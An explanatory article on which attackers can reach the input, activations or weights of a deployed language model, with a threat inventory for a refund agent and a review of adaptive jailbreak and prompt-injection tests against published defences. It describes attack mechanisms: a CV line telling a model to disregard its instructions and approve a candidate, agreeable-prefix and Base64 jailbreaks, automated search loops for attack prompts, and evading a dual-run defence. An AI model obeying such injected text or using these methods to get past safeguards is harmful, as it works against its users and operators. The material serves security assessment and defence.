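# Attacker access levels and attack types against deployed language models

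## The parts of a deployed language model that an attacker can reach

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. A deployed language model is one that people use through a product, such as a chat assistant or a coding program. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count the prompts, document stores, tools, monitoring software and human operators as parts of the deployed system, along with the network. An attacker is someone who deliberately makes this system behave in a way its owner or its users would not accept. How much damage an attacker can do, and for how long, depends on which step in producing an answer they tamper with.

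### How a request becomes one sequence

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that the company released in August 2025 for anyone to download. It includes a complete sample request, in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The request begins with a system message that identifies the model as ChatGPT, gives the date and sets the amount of reasoning. A developer message follows, in which whoever builds the product asks for a friendly tone and describes one tool, a function that returns the current weather for a city. The user's question comes last. Software joins these pieces end to end, with special markers around each, and adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. The standing instructions that precede the user's words make up the system prompt.

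In many products, a retrieval system also searches a database or the web for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a financial assistant. When the user asks about a company's cash flow, the system supplies the model with the question and two documents on the company's quarterly results. The whole joined sequence is the model's context.

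The user may have written very little of the prompt that a deployed model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding program Codex assembles a prompt. OpenAI's server determines the system message and the order of the opening items, while the program on the user's machine supplies the list of tools and further instructions. Before the user's first message, Codex also inserts a description of what it is allowed to do on the machine, instructions from several sources and the name of the current folder. Someone other than the user can add text to the prompt through each of these parts.

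The network computes with numbers, so a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The resulting list of integers is the input, x. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 entries, including special markers.

### How the layers turn the sequence into an answer

A table inside the model swaps each token for a vector, which in the gpt-oss models is a list of 2,880 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in the larger model. Researchers at Anthropic, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, described the path through the layers as a residual stream: each layer reads from the stream and adds its own result to it. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h_l for the state of the stream after layer l,

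h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1); θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers learned in training. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion of them, stored in a 60.8 GiB file. The states h_l are activations, intermediate numbers that the server computes from x while producing an answer. Each token has its own h_l at every layer, which adds up to about 104,000 numbers per token in gpt-oss-120b. Other open models have the same structure but differ in size. The 18 models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) have between 24 and 80 layers, with streams 2,880 to 8,192 numbers wide.

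The function f_l has two parts. One part, which holds about 98% of the weights in gpt-oss-120b, transforms each token's vector separately. The other part, attention, adds information from earlier tokens. Half of the attention layers in gpt-oss use only the most recent 128 tokens, but the rest can use the whole context, up to 131,072 tokens. A sentence deep inside a long document can therefore directly affect the next word of the answer.

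After the last layer, the state at the final token gives a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. The server draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation. For a whole answer y,

y ~ p_θ(· | x), where p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y_1 | x) · p_θ(y_2 | x, y_1) · p_θ(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) · …

Generation stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Each new token becomes part of the context for the next, so an attacker who can influence the first words of an answer also influences the rest.

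In the weather example, the model first produces a short piece of text that names the weather function and gives San Francisco as the location. A program around the model then runs the function, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. A system that works in this loop is an agent. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message, and that the files it edits and the commands it runs are often a larger part of its output than the text it finally shows the user. For this reason, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that the danger of a string depends on the system around the model, since text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can do harm in an agent with permission to write to a database. The loop also gives attackers a second way to reach the model, because a tool result may be a web page or email that the attacker wrote.

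### Input, activations and weights

An attacker can change three things in this process: the input x, the activations h_l and the weights θ. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates attacks through the input from "model tampering", in which the attacker modifies activations or weights. Some of the paper's attacks perturb the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. This counts as a change to h_0 rather than x because typed text generally can't produce the altered vectors, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals.

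An attacker's access determines which of the three they can change. Anyone who can type into the product controls part of x. Changing h_l requires access inside the serving system, and changing θ requires the weights file or a service that fine-tunes the model.

A change to x lasts as long as the text stays in the context. Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request, so a hostile passage that arrives in a tool result at the second step is still there at the tenth. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the passage's influence may survive in that version. A new conversation normally starts without the passage, unless storage outside the model brings it back. For example, another user's search may fetch the same planted web page, or an assistant with a memory feature may save a hostile note and reload it in a later conversation. The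 operator places the system prompt in front of every user's words, so someone who can rewrite it on the server affects all users until the operator restores it, even though the change is only to x.

The server computes activations for each request and then discards them, except for a cache of attention results (the KV cache) that saves it from processing the same text twice. An attacker who replaces h_l with h_l + δ, where δ is a vector that pushes the answer in a chosen direction, must therefore repeat the change for the next request. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a proposal for verifying that a server has run the right computation, names compromised serving machines and injected code as realistic causes of tampering. Injected code can repeat the change for every request. The altered program persists in that case, and the operator can end the attack by restoring clean software without changing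 the weights.

If an attacker changes θ, every later answer comes from the altered model, whatever the user types, because the server uses the same weights for everyone. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, explains that the effect may appear on all inputs or only on those that contain a particular trigger, that a filter that inspects inputs finds nothing unusual in them, and that removing the change may take expensive retraining. Controls outside the model still help. For example, if the attacker has altered the weights so that the model never ends its answers, an external length limit cuts them off.

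A person who downloads a model and alters the copy affects only those who use that copy. According to *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of deliberate weight edits, an edit may not survive every later transformation of the model or work in every context. An operator who fine-tunes or compresses a tampered model may accidentally weaken the edit, but this is not a reliable defense.

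### Where the weights come from

The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in stages. The first stage, pretraining, costs the most. The model processes a large body of text, trillions of tokens for gpt-oss, and an algorithm adjusts θ so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip, so few organisations pretrain their own models. Much of the pretraining text usually comes from the public internet, where strangers can post.

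Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same next-token objective on a far smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with example answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm adjusts θ to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, or from checking the result, as with a maths problem. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach the gpt-oss models to reason and use tools, and during this later stage it also trained them to refuse harmful requests.

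The company that develops a model usually runs all three stages, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that several organisations often share the work on one product, with one collecting data, another training the model, and a third adapting it and building the application. Even ordinary customers can fine-tune a model, either through a paid service or on weights they have downloaded. Refusal behaviour is stored in θ along with everything else the model has learned, so further training can change it. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss documentation that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away after release, and that the company would be unable to revoke access.

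### One channel for instructions and data

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications against a list of requirements. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The article uses this case to explain why prompt injection differs from SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is a language for querying databases, and in an SQL injection an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

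A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. A recruiter's instruction and a candidate's CV are both tokens in the input x, they pass through the same layers, and the output is always a prediction of the next token. Markers around each message indicate its source, and OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank instructions by source, with system messages at the top and tool results at the bottom. But this ranking is a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism enforces it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how several models represent the source of a passage internally, and found that the passage's style affects this more than its marker does. A model can therefore treat text in a web page as a user's request if it is written like one.

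Researchers differ on how far anyone can fix this. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible as long as instructions and data share one vector space and the architecture does not enforce a separation. The proof leaves open how rare successful attacks could become, and architectures that do separate the two might escape the result. David C is less categorical about the theory but reaches a similar practical conclusion, that designers should assume the model can be confused and limit what it can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even a clean separation would not be enough. An agent that ignores every instruction in a document may still copy a false account number from it into a payment, because the document was supposed to supply the number.

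### What attackers want

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative models by four goals:

- Disrupting availability, so that other people cannot get timely or consistent service. An attacker alters the weights so that answers almost never end, and each request ties up the hardware until a length limit stops it.
- Violating integrity, so that the system works for the attacker instead of for its intended purpose. The line hidden in the CV gets an unqualified candidate an interview.
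- Compromising privacy, by extracting information that the attacker has no right to. A command in a web page leads an agent to upload a file of passwords to a stranger's server.
- Enabling misuse, by getting past limits that the owner has placed on the system. A user rewords a request for help with a crime until the model stops refusing.

In misuse, the user may be the attacker and have no wish to harm the service, whereas in the other three cases the user is often the victim. One technique can also serve several goals. NIST lists indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads for someone else, under availability, integrity and privacy. An agent that passes a test for leaking files may still give its user a false summary of the page that contained the attack.

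## Listing who can reach which part

Different people can reach the input, the activations and the weights of a deployed model, so an assessment starts by listing everyone who could interfere with the system and what each of them can see and change.

### NIST's four capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues describe four capabilities that an attacker on a generative model may have. An attacker with query access can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, as every customer of a chat product can. Some services also let the caller make particular tokens more likely or adjust the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and some return probabilities along with the text. An attacker with resource control can modify documents, web pages or other material that the model will read at run time. The job candidate who hid a line in a CV had resource control and needed no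 account on the recruiter's system.

An attacker with training data control can insert or modify some of a developer's training examples. An attacker with model control can modify the model's weights. NIST counts public fine-tuning services and openly available weights as sources of model control, so an attacker may not need to break in. Anyone who downloads published weights has model control over their own copy.

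One person may have several of these capabilities or gain them one after another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, plants text in a public web page, waits for the model to retrieve it, and uses the agent's resulting behaviour to get further access.

### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues treat knowledge as a separate dimension, because an attacker who cannot modify the weights may still build a better attack by studying them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three settings:

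- White-box: the attacker knows the architecture and the weights, can observe the internal states, and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to any number in the model or its input would change the output.
- Black-box with output scores: the attacker can send any input and receives the model's score for every possible next token, but sees nothing of the weights or internal states.
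- Black-box with text only: the attacker can send any input and sees only the finished answer.

In all three settings, Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips could break it in a day.

The access setting depends on the attacker as well as the model. A company that calls a model through a programming interface (API) may receive output scores, while its customers see only the text the company passes on. An attacker can also learn more over time. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which researchers used queries alone to recover the width of the internal vectors of commercial models, along with the weights of one layer. They call access between the extremes gray-box, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

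More knowledge of a model doesn't always make an attack stronger. Gradients suit continuous numbers, but a prompt consists of discrete tokens, and a small change in wording can change the answer unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. A model that withstands a white-box gradient attack may therefore still fail against someone who can only send it prompts.

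### Reading and writing

The inventory should record reading and writing separately for each part of the system, because attackers often have one without the other. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes an attacker who can write to a model's weights without having read them. The attacker knows only the architecture, which is public. They use any available model with the same architecture to find which stored bits do the most damage when flipped, then cause hardware faults at the matching places in the victim's memory. The attack requires knowing where the weights sit in memory, but not their values.

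Other attackers can read parts of a system but not change them. If a company serves an open-weight model, anyone can download the same weights and inspect them, but not change the company's copy. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists attacks that recover a language model's input and output from traces in a processor's cache.

The attacker in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* can read and write the whole weights file before the victim receives it. This could be a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over a publishing account, or someone who intercepts the download. Once the model is running, this attacker sees none of the victim's queries, outputs or internal states. An ordinary customer sees outputs but can't read or write the weights. Because each has access the other lacks, attackers can't be ranked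 on a single scale with users at the bottom and holders of the weights at the top. An assessor who ranks them this way may test only against the top and assume that the result covers everyone below.

### Serving access

NIST's four capabilities don't include overwriting a model's internal states while it runs. The attacker in *Activation Surgery* (2026) runs the model on several inputs, records the internal states, and then overwrites selected states at chosen layers while the model is generating an answer. The prompt and the weights stay the same. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) uses a similar attacker, who replaces the states at the positions of the user's words while the model is still processing the prompt.

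Neither attack requires a hostile document or poisoned training data, and neither fits model control, which NIST defines as the ability to modify parameters. Query access doesn't cover them either, because it doesn't let an attacker overwrite an internal state. NIST's closest category is control over source code, such as a third-party library that the machine-learning program uses, but NIST lists it only for predictive models, which classify or score inputs, and not for generative ones. AISI Japan comes closer, since its "model" attack surface includes loading mechanisms and runtime memory. But it groups these with the weights file, even though changes to activations are much shorter-lived than changes to weights.

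A fifth level, serving access, is the ability to read or change what happens inside the system that runs the model, without changing the stored weights. According to *Activation Surgery*, people have this access on personal workstations and self-hosted servers, in customised serving software, and in engineering pipelines where staff routinely insert code between layers to log internal states or measure delays. The interfaces of closed models do not normally offer it, so *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* presents its experiments as a model of a compromised or researcher-controlled system, not a remote customer.

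Besides reaching activations, someone with access to the serving system can rewrite the system prompt or alter the answer after the model has produced it. *TensorCommitments* gives swapped names and subtly reversed policies as examples of such forgery. The bit flips in *Invisible Hands* also fall under serving access. They change θ only in the server's memory, so reloading the intact file undoes them.

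Some people gain a narrow form of serving access without logging in to the server. *BlockJack* (2026) describes how one customer of a shared server can attack another by corrupting the table that records which cached data belongs to which request, so that one customer's request reads text from another's. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, failed to keep cached conversations separate in tests using only valid requests. *HijackKV* (2026) states that earlier attacks that modified the cache needed system-level access, and it studies the reuse of cached text as another way to take over a model's answers. An inventory should therefore list customers of a shared server as possible holders of serving access, even if the operator never meant to give them any.

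### The access levels side by side

The table has two rows for model control because an attacker who changes their own copy of a model has different victims from one who changes a copy that other people use.

| Access level | Who typically has it | Attack type | Stage of influence | How long the effect lasts | Usual victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Any user of the product or its API | Direct prompting attack, including jailbreaks; extraction of private information | Input context | While the text stays in the conversation | The operator, or people outside the system whom the output harms |
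| Resource control | Anyone who can edit a page, send an email or file a document that the model will read | Indirect prompt injection | Input context | While the text stays in the context; longer if a memory or database brings it back | Usually the user |
| Serving access | The operator's engineers, the hosting company, authors of serving software, intruders; sometimes other customers | Changes to activations, cached state or the system prompt; reading other people's conversations | Loading and serving, or the computation of a single answer | One answer for a single change to activations; until someone restores clean software if code repeats it | Users and the operator |
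| Model control over one's own copy | Anyone who downloads open weights or pays for fine-tuning | Removal of refusals | Training, or direct editing of the weights | As long as anyone uses that copy | People outside the system |
| Model control over a copy that others use | Publishers of weights, insiders, intruders | Implanted backdoors and other changes to the weights | Training, or loading of an altered file | Until the operator replaces the weights | Everyone who relies on that copy |
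| Training data control | Anyone whose text a developer collects; data suppliers and paid raters | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Training | Often for the life of the model and of models built on it | Users of every product built on the model |

In a direct prompting attack, the system's own user attacks it through the prompt. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that gets past restrictions on the output. Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user defeats the intentions of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider defeats the intentions of the user.

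### Where other schemes differ

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list seven types of attacker. They distinguish two types with query access, an ordinary prompt user and an adaptive one who sends many queries and uses the responses to improve each attack. They also separate people who supply fine-tuning data or small add-on sets of weights from people who tamper with finished models and software packages. NIST instead counts both a fine-tuning service and open weights as model control. The seventh type is an insider or operator with privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores, model versions or deployment settings. This type overlaps with serving access, but their description of it does not include activations.

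Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, define an attacker by four switches in a mathematical game. The model goes through several rounds of training. An attacker with the switch "see_model" can inspect the model that a round produces, and one with "inject_learn" can replace the data for a round. After training, "black_box" allows queries to the finished model. The attacker then picks a prompt and, with "inject_infer", the surrounding context as well. The attacker wins if the answer breaks a rule that defines which answers are correct, useful and harmless. The attacker's advantage is

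Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

where p is the probability of an acceptable answer when nobody is attacking. Subtracting 1 − p means that the attacker gets no credit for mistakes the model would have made anyway. The game also excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to claim that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

This scheme separates reading the model from writing to its inputs more clearly than NIST's four capabilities do. But the training and answering procedures in the game always run as their designers intended, and an attacker can change only what goes into them. The scheme therefore excludes an attacker who edits finished weights or overwrites activations, and a proof of security in this game would not cover a compromised server. It also excludes the gray-box attacker of *Invisible Hands*, because Villa and colleagues do not model partial knowledge.

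The schemes also differ on how long prompt injection lasts. Villa and colleagues classify it as transient, lasting only one interaction or session. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow for instructions that persist in stored memory. The second view fits agents better, and an assessor can determine which applies to a given product by checking what it saves between conversations.

These sources use the word "poisoning" differently. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang apply it to training data, retrieval databases, tool descriptions, saved memories and monitoring logs. AISI Japan calls attacks on retrieval databases "knowledge poisoning", while Vassilev and colleagues discuss them under indirect prompt injection. The remedies also differ, because an operator can delete a bad document from a database but not what a model has already learned from one. It is clearer to use "data poisoning" only for training data.

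The sources disagree most about the access a backdoor attack requires. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so someone has to implant the behaviour and someone has to supply the trigger. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who has white-box access when implanting the backdoor but needs only black-box access to trigger it. Villa and colleagues treat a backdoor purely as a training attack, and say that the attacker needs to know something about the training text but nothing about the model's internals. For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues say that the attacker must control both the training data and the inputs at run time.

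Part of this disagreement comes from different ways of implanting a backdoor. A person who publishes poisoned web pages needs no access to the model, while the supplier in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* edits the weights. The inventory should list people who could implant a backdoor separately from people who could supply its trigger. The trigger may come from a user or from a stranger's email. If it is an ordinary phrase, a customer may type it by chance.

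### Example: an agent that issues refunds

Suppose a company uses an agent for customer service that reads incoming email, looks up orders and can issue refunds. At first the company uses a hosted model, sending each request to a model provider and getting an answer back. Later it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The table lists who could attack the agent in each case.

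| Attacker | Hosted model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who emails the agent | Can send text and see replies | The same, and can study the weights |
| Third party whose text reaches an email or order record | Resource control | The same, and can study the weights |
| The company's own staff | Can change instructions, help documents and refund limits, and read logs | Also serving access and model control |
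| Suppliers of agent software and plug-ins | Whatever their code can reach, such as mail and the refund tool | The same |
| Suppliers of serving software | Can reach the agent through the provider's servers | Can reach the agent through the company's servers |
| The model provider's staff, and intruders there | Serving access and model control | None |
| Other customers on the same hardware | Possible serving access through faults | None on dedicated machines; possible on shared ones |
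| Publishers of the weights, and anyone who intercepts the download | None | Model control before the file arrives |
| People who plant text in training data | Training data control | The same |

The sender of an email may be a user or a source of outside content, depending on how the agent handles the email. When the agent answers customers directly, a customer is its user, so a false story told to get a refund is a direct prompting attack. When an employee asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the same email is outside content, and hostile instructions in it are an indirect prompt injection against the employee. A customer who receives replies can see what failed and try again, while the sender of an email that the agent only summarises may have to write it without seeing how the agent responds. An innocent customer can also pass on an attack by forwarding a message from a fraudster.

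Self-hosting removes the provider's staff and its other customers from the list. But if the company rents its machines, the cloud company's staff may belong on the list. AISI Japan includes an attack that recovers a language model's input through control of the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among its tenants.

The move also gives everyone on the list more knowledge. Any customer can download the same model and practise an attack on it thousands of times without leaving a trace in the company's logs. Customers still lack the system prompt and the descriptions of the agent's tools, and if the company fine-tuned the model privately, their copy would differ from the one it runs. A hosted model makes this preparation harder but not impossible, because some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones, as Vassilev and colleagues note.

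The company also has to check the weights file, restrict access to the servers and install security fixes for the serving software, all of which the provider used to do. The study of vLLM and SGLang also found requests that slowed down other people's requests and some that made the service unavailable. On the company's own server, its customers share the cache, so a failure to keep their data separate could show one customer's correspondence to another.

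Anyone can remove the refusals from their own copy of the open model, but that copy can't issue the company's refunds. The company can therefore leave this attacker out of its inventory, but the developer who publishes the weights should include them.

### Attackers that inventories often miss

Inventories tend to concentrate on outsiders and leave out suppliers. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a shop that adds another firm's chatbot to its website by loading that firm's code. If an attacker compromises the supplier, the code can reach a logged-in customer's data and conversation history. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add less obvious suppliers, those who provide model repositories, add-on files and tokenizers. A repository may contain a program that runs when the operator loads the model, and a small add-on file can change the model's behaviour without changing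 the main weights. An altered tokenizer can also do damage by changing how the system splits up dangerous strings.

Insiders are easy to miss because NIST's list describes capabilities rather than people. An assessor can list which employees and contractors currently have each of the five access levels. In the refund example, an employee who can edit the help documents has resource control, and one who can change the system prompt has serving access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also mention insiders who block a rollback, which would keep a harmful change in place after it was discovered.

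A company that uses a hosted model is still exposed to attacks on the model's training, though it is common to assume otherwise, and it has to rely on the provider to check the training text. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on training datasets that are lists of web addresses. An attacker who buys a domain on the list can replace its pages before a developer downloads them. Later stages of training are also open to attack, since developers may collect example answers and ratings from large numbers of people.

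The company can also create exposure itself by paying the provider to fine-tune the model on old customer emails, because everyone who wrote one has then contributed training data. AISI Japan likewise counts users' inputs as part of the training surface when a system keeps learning from them. In both cases, a person with query access also gains control over some of the training data, so the inventory needs a new entry for that person.

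Public test sets are a poor guide to which attackers belong on the list. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks from 932 papers by the attacker's target and the layer of defence bypassed, giving 24 combinations. The three main test sets they examined cover at most six of these. Neither those sets nor three additional ones test attacks on a model's internals or attacks that disrupt the service. The study leaves out attacks on training. An assessor who relied on the available tests would therefore have no entry for changed activations or planted training data.

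## Testing what a user can do through the prompt

An attacker with only query access can't change the operator's system prompt s or the weights θ, only their own text, u. They look for a prompt that maximises

Pr[J(y) = 1], where y ~ p_θ(· | s, u)

Here J is a judge that returns 1 if the answer gives the attacker what they wanted, such as working malware or a refund the customer isn't owed. The attacker can open a new conversation and try again as often as the service allows. A test's result therefore depends on how hard the tester searches for u and on which answers J scores as 1.

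### Why refusals fail

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the two standard explanations for why safety training fails. The first is that a model has competing objectives. It is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. For example, a user can tell the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The instruction is harmless by itself, but once the answer begins that way, the most plausible continuation is to comply with the request.

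The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. A model may have learned from the web to read Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while nearly all its refusal examples were in plain language. Such a model can understand a harmful request in Base64 without having learned to refuse it.

Developers can fix a mismatch by adding refusals in the missing format. Conflicts between objectives are harder to train away because context should sometimes change the answer. For example, a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a dose. Recent results are consistent with this difference. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) wrapped harmful requests in six fixed disguises, including Base64, ciphers and a well-known role-play template. Out of 46,956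 attempts on each model, 0.17% succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. Attacks that gave a plausible reason for the request, such as research on coercion or a violent scene in a novel, succeeded much more often.

### The search loop

Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores each by trying it on the target, selects the most promising, and updates the method of proposing before the next round. If the score records only success or failure, all failures look alike and the loop becomes a random search, so attackers look for a score that also shows which failures came close.

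In the reinforcement learning version, a second language model writes the prompts. It sends one to the defended system, sees the response and the score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. The best of the five scores becomes the session's reward, r. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions on each test case and trained the attacking model with an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each session with others on the same case:

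A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The algorithm makes choices from sessions with a positive A_i more likely and choices from the other sessions less likely. It updates only the attacking model's weights, not the target's.

The evolutionary version changes no model weights and keeps a database of past attempts. At each step, the program prompts a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in these experiments) with a few of these attempts, their scores and the target's responses to generate eight new variants. A separate critic model grades each result from 1 to 10. The database groups attempts by length and diversity and keeps the best in each group, to prevent the search from settling on one idea too early.

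People can run the same loop themselves. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an attack into a text box, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, then revised the attack. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked. A fourth version of the loop uses gradients and needs the model's weights.

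### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported testing these methods on 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had claimed attack success rates near zero, usually after a static test, which replays a fixed set of known attacks. Adaptive attacks, which the researchers tailored to each defence, succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the defences.

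Only two of the 12 defences target jailbreaks. The researchers tested both on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help such as building weapons or writing phishing emails. RPO adds a passage optimised to block harmful answers to the prompt. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, and a gradient attack 96%. Circuit Breakers trains the model on examples of attacks, and the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it every time.

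The other ten defences target prompt injection, but the attacks on them use the same loop. StruQ trains a model to ignore commands in the data it processes, and the attack succeeded in every case tested. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while reading a suspicious text, and rejects the text if the model fails. The attack got past this check and switched the main model to a different task, which the model did with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

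The researchers tested the remaining eight defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, travel bookings and files. The evolutionary search had up to 800 queries per scenario. Against MetaSecAlign, a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's static attack succeeded in 5% of scenarios and the evolutionary search in 96%. The table gives the same two figures for the other seven defences on two models.

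| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a small classifier | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
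| PromptGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with Google's own detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a different request and flags tool calls that recur | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to compare defences, because they followed each defence's original benchmark and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against that defence. Comparisons within the table are also risky, because each figure comes from a single run per scenario and runs vary a lot. They expect more parallel attempts would break GPT-5 Mini as well. The experiments don't show that every possible defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because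 the attack can't succeed against those in most of the chosen scenarios.

At least one human competitor succeeded at each challenge. The evolutionary search attempted 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three participants who tried all 29, one did better than the search, with 75%, and the other two did worse.

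### How to recognise a weak test

The GPT-5 Mini figures in the table show how a static test can mislead. The benchmark's attack never succeeded against this model, with or without a defence. A vendor who tested only the defended system could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%, even though the defence contributed nothing. An assessor should therefore ask for the result on the same system with the defence switched off. If that rate is also near zero, the test is too weak to measure the defence.

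A test should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model had no information about the defence. MELON uses a second run and relies on the attacker not expecting it. When the researchers explained this to the attacking model, it wrote attacks that behaved differently in the two runs and succeeded in 95% of scenarios. Details of a defence tend to leak, so it is safer to plan around the 95% figure.

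The attack also needs enough tries. If each one succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, a prompt that works on average once in 500 tries would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some requests may never succeed, so testers should plot successes against the number of queries and see where the curve flattens. The curve for the evolutionary search usually flattened after 100 to 200 queries. A flat curve can still mislead. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement learning attack made no progress at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them, so a tester who stopped early would have passed the defence.

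In the competition, only 0.2% of individual submissions succeeded with Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, but participants still beat the challenge. The success rate per attempt helps estimate how much effort an attack takes. For a harm that needs to happen only once, the assessor should also know the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

Someone also has to read the apparent successes. The attacker in the StruQ experiment found that repeating a string many times raised its score, which exploited the scoring and revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. Checking how well the defended system still does its job is also worthwhile. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate, but it also cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

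Even a test that does all this can show only that capable attackers tried hard to break the defence and failed, which doesn't prove that the defence is secure.

### What an API adds

Three features that some APIs offer can help an attacker even if the weights stay secret.

The first is returned probabilities. A model may refuse a thousand differently worded requests in the same sentence, so that someone who sees only text can't tell which came closest to working. Probabilities can reveal this. For a target text t of n tokens, an attacker can compute the perplexity

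exp(−(1/n) · Σ_i log p_θ(t_i | s, u, t_1, …, t_(i−1)))

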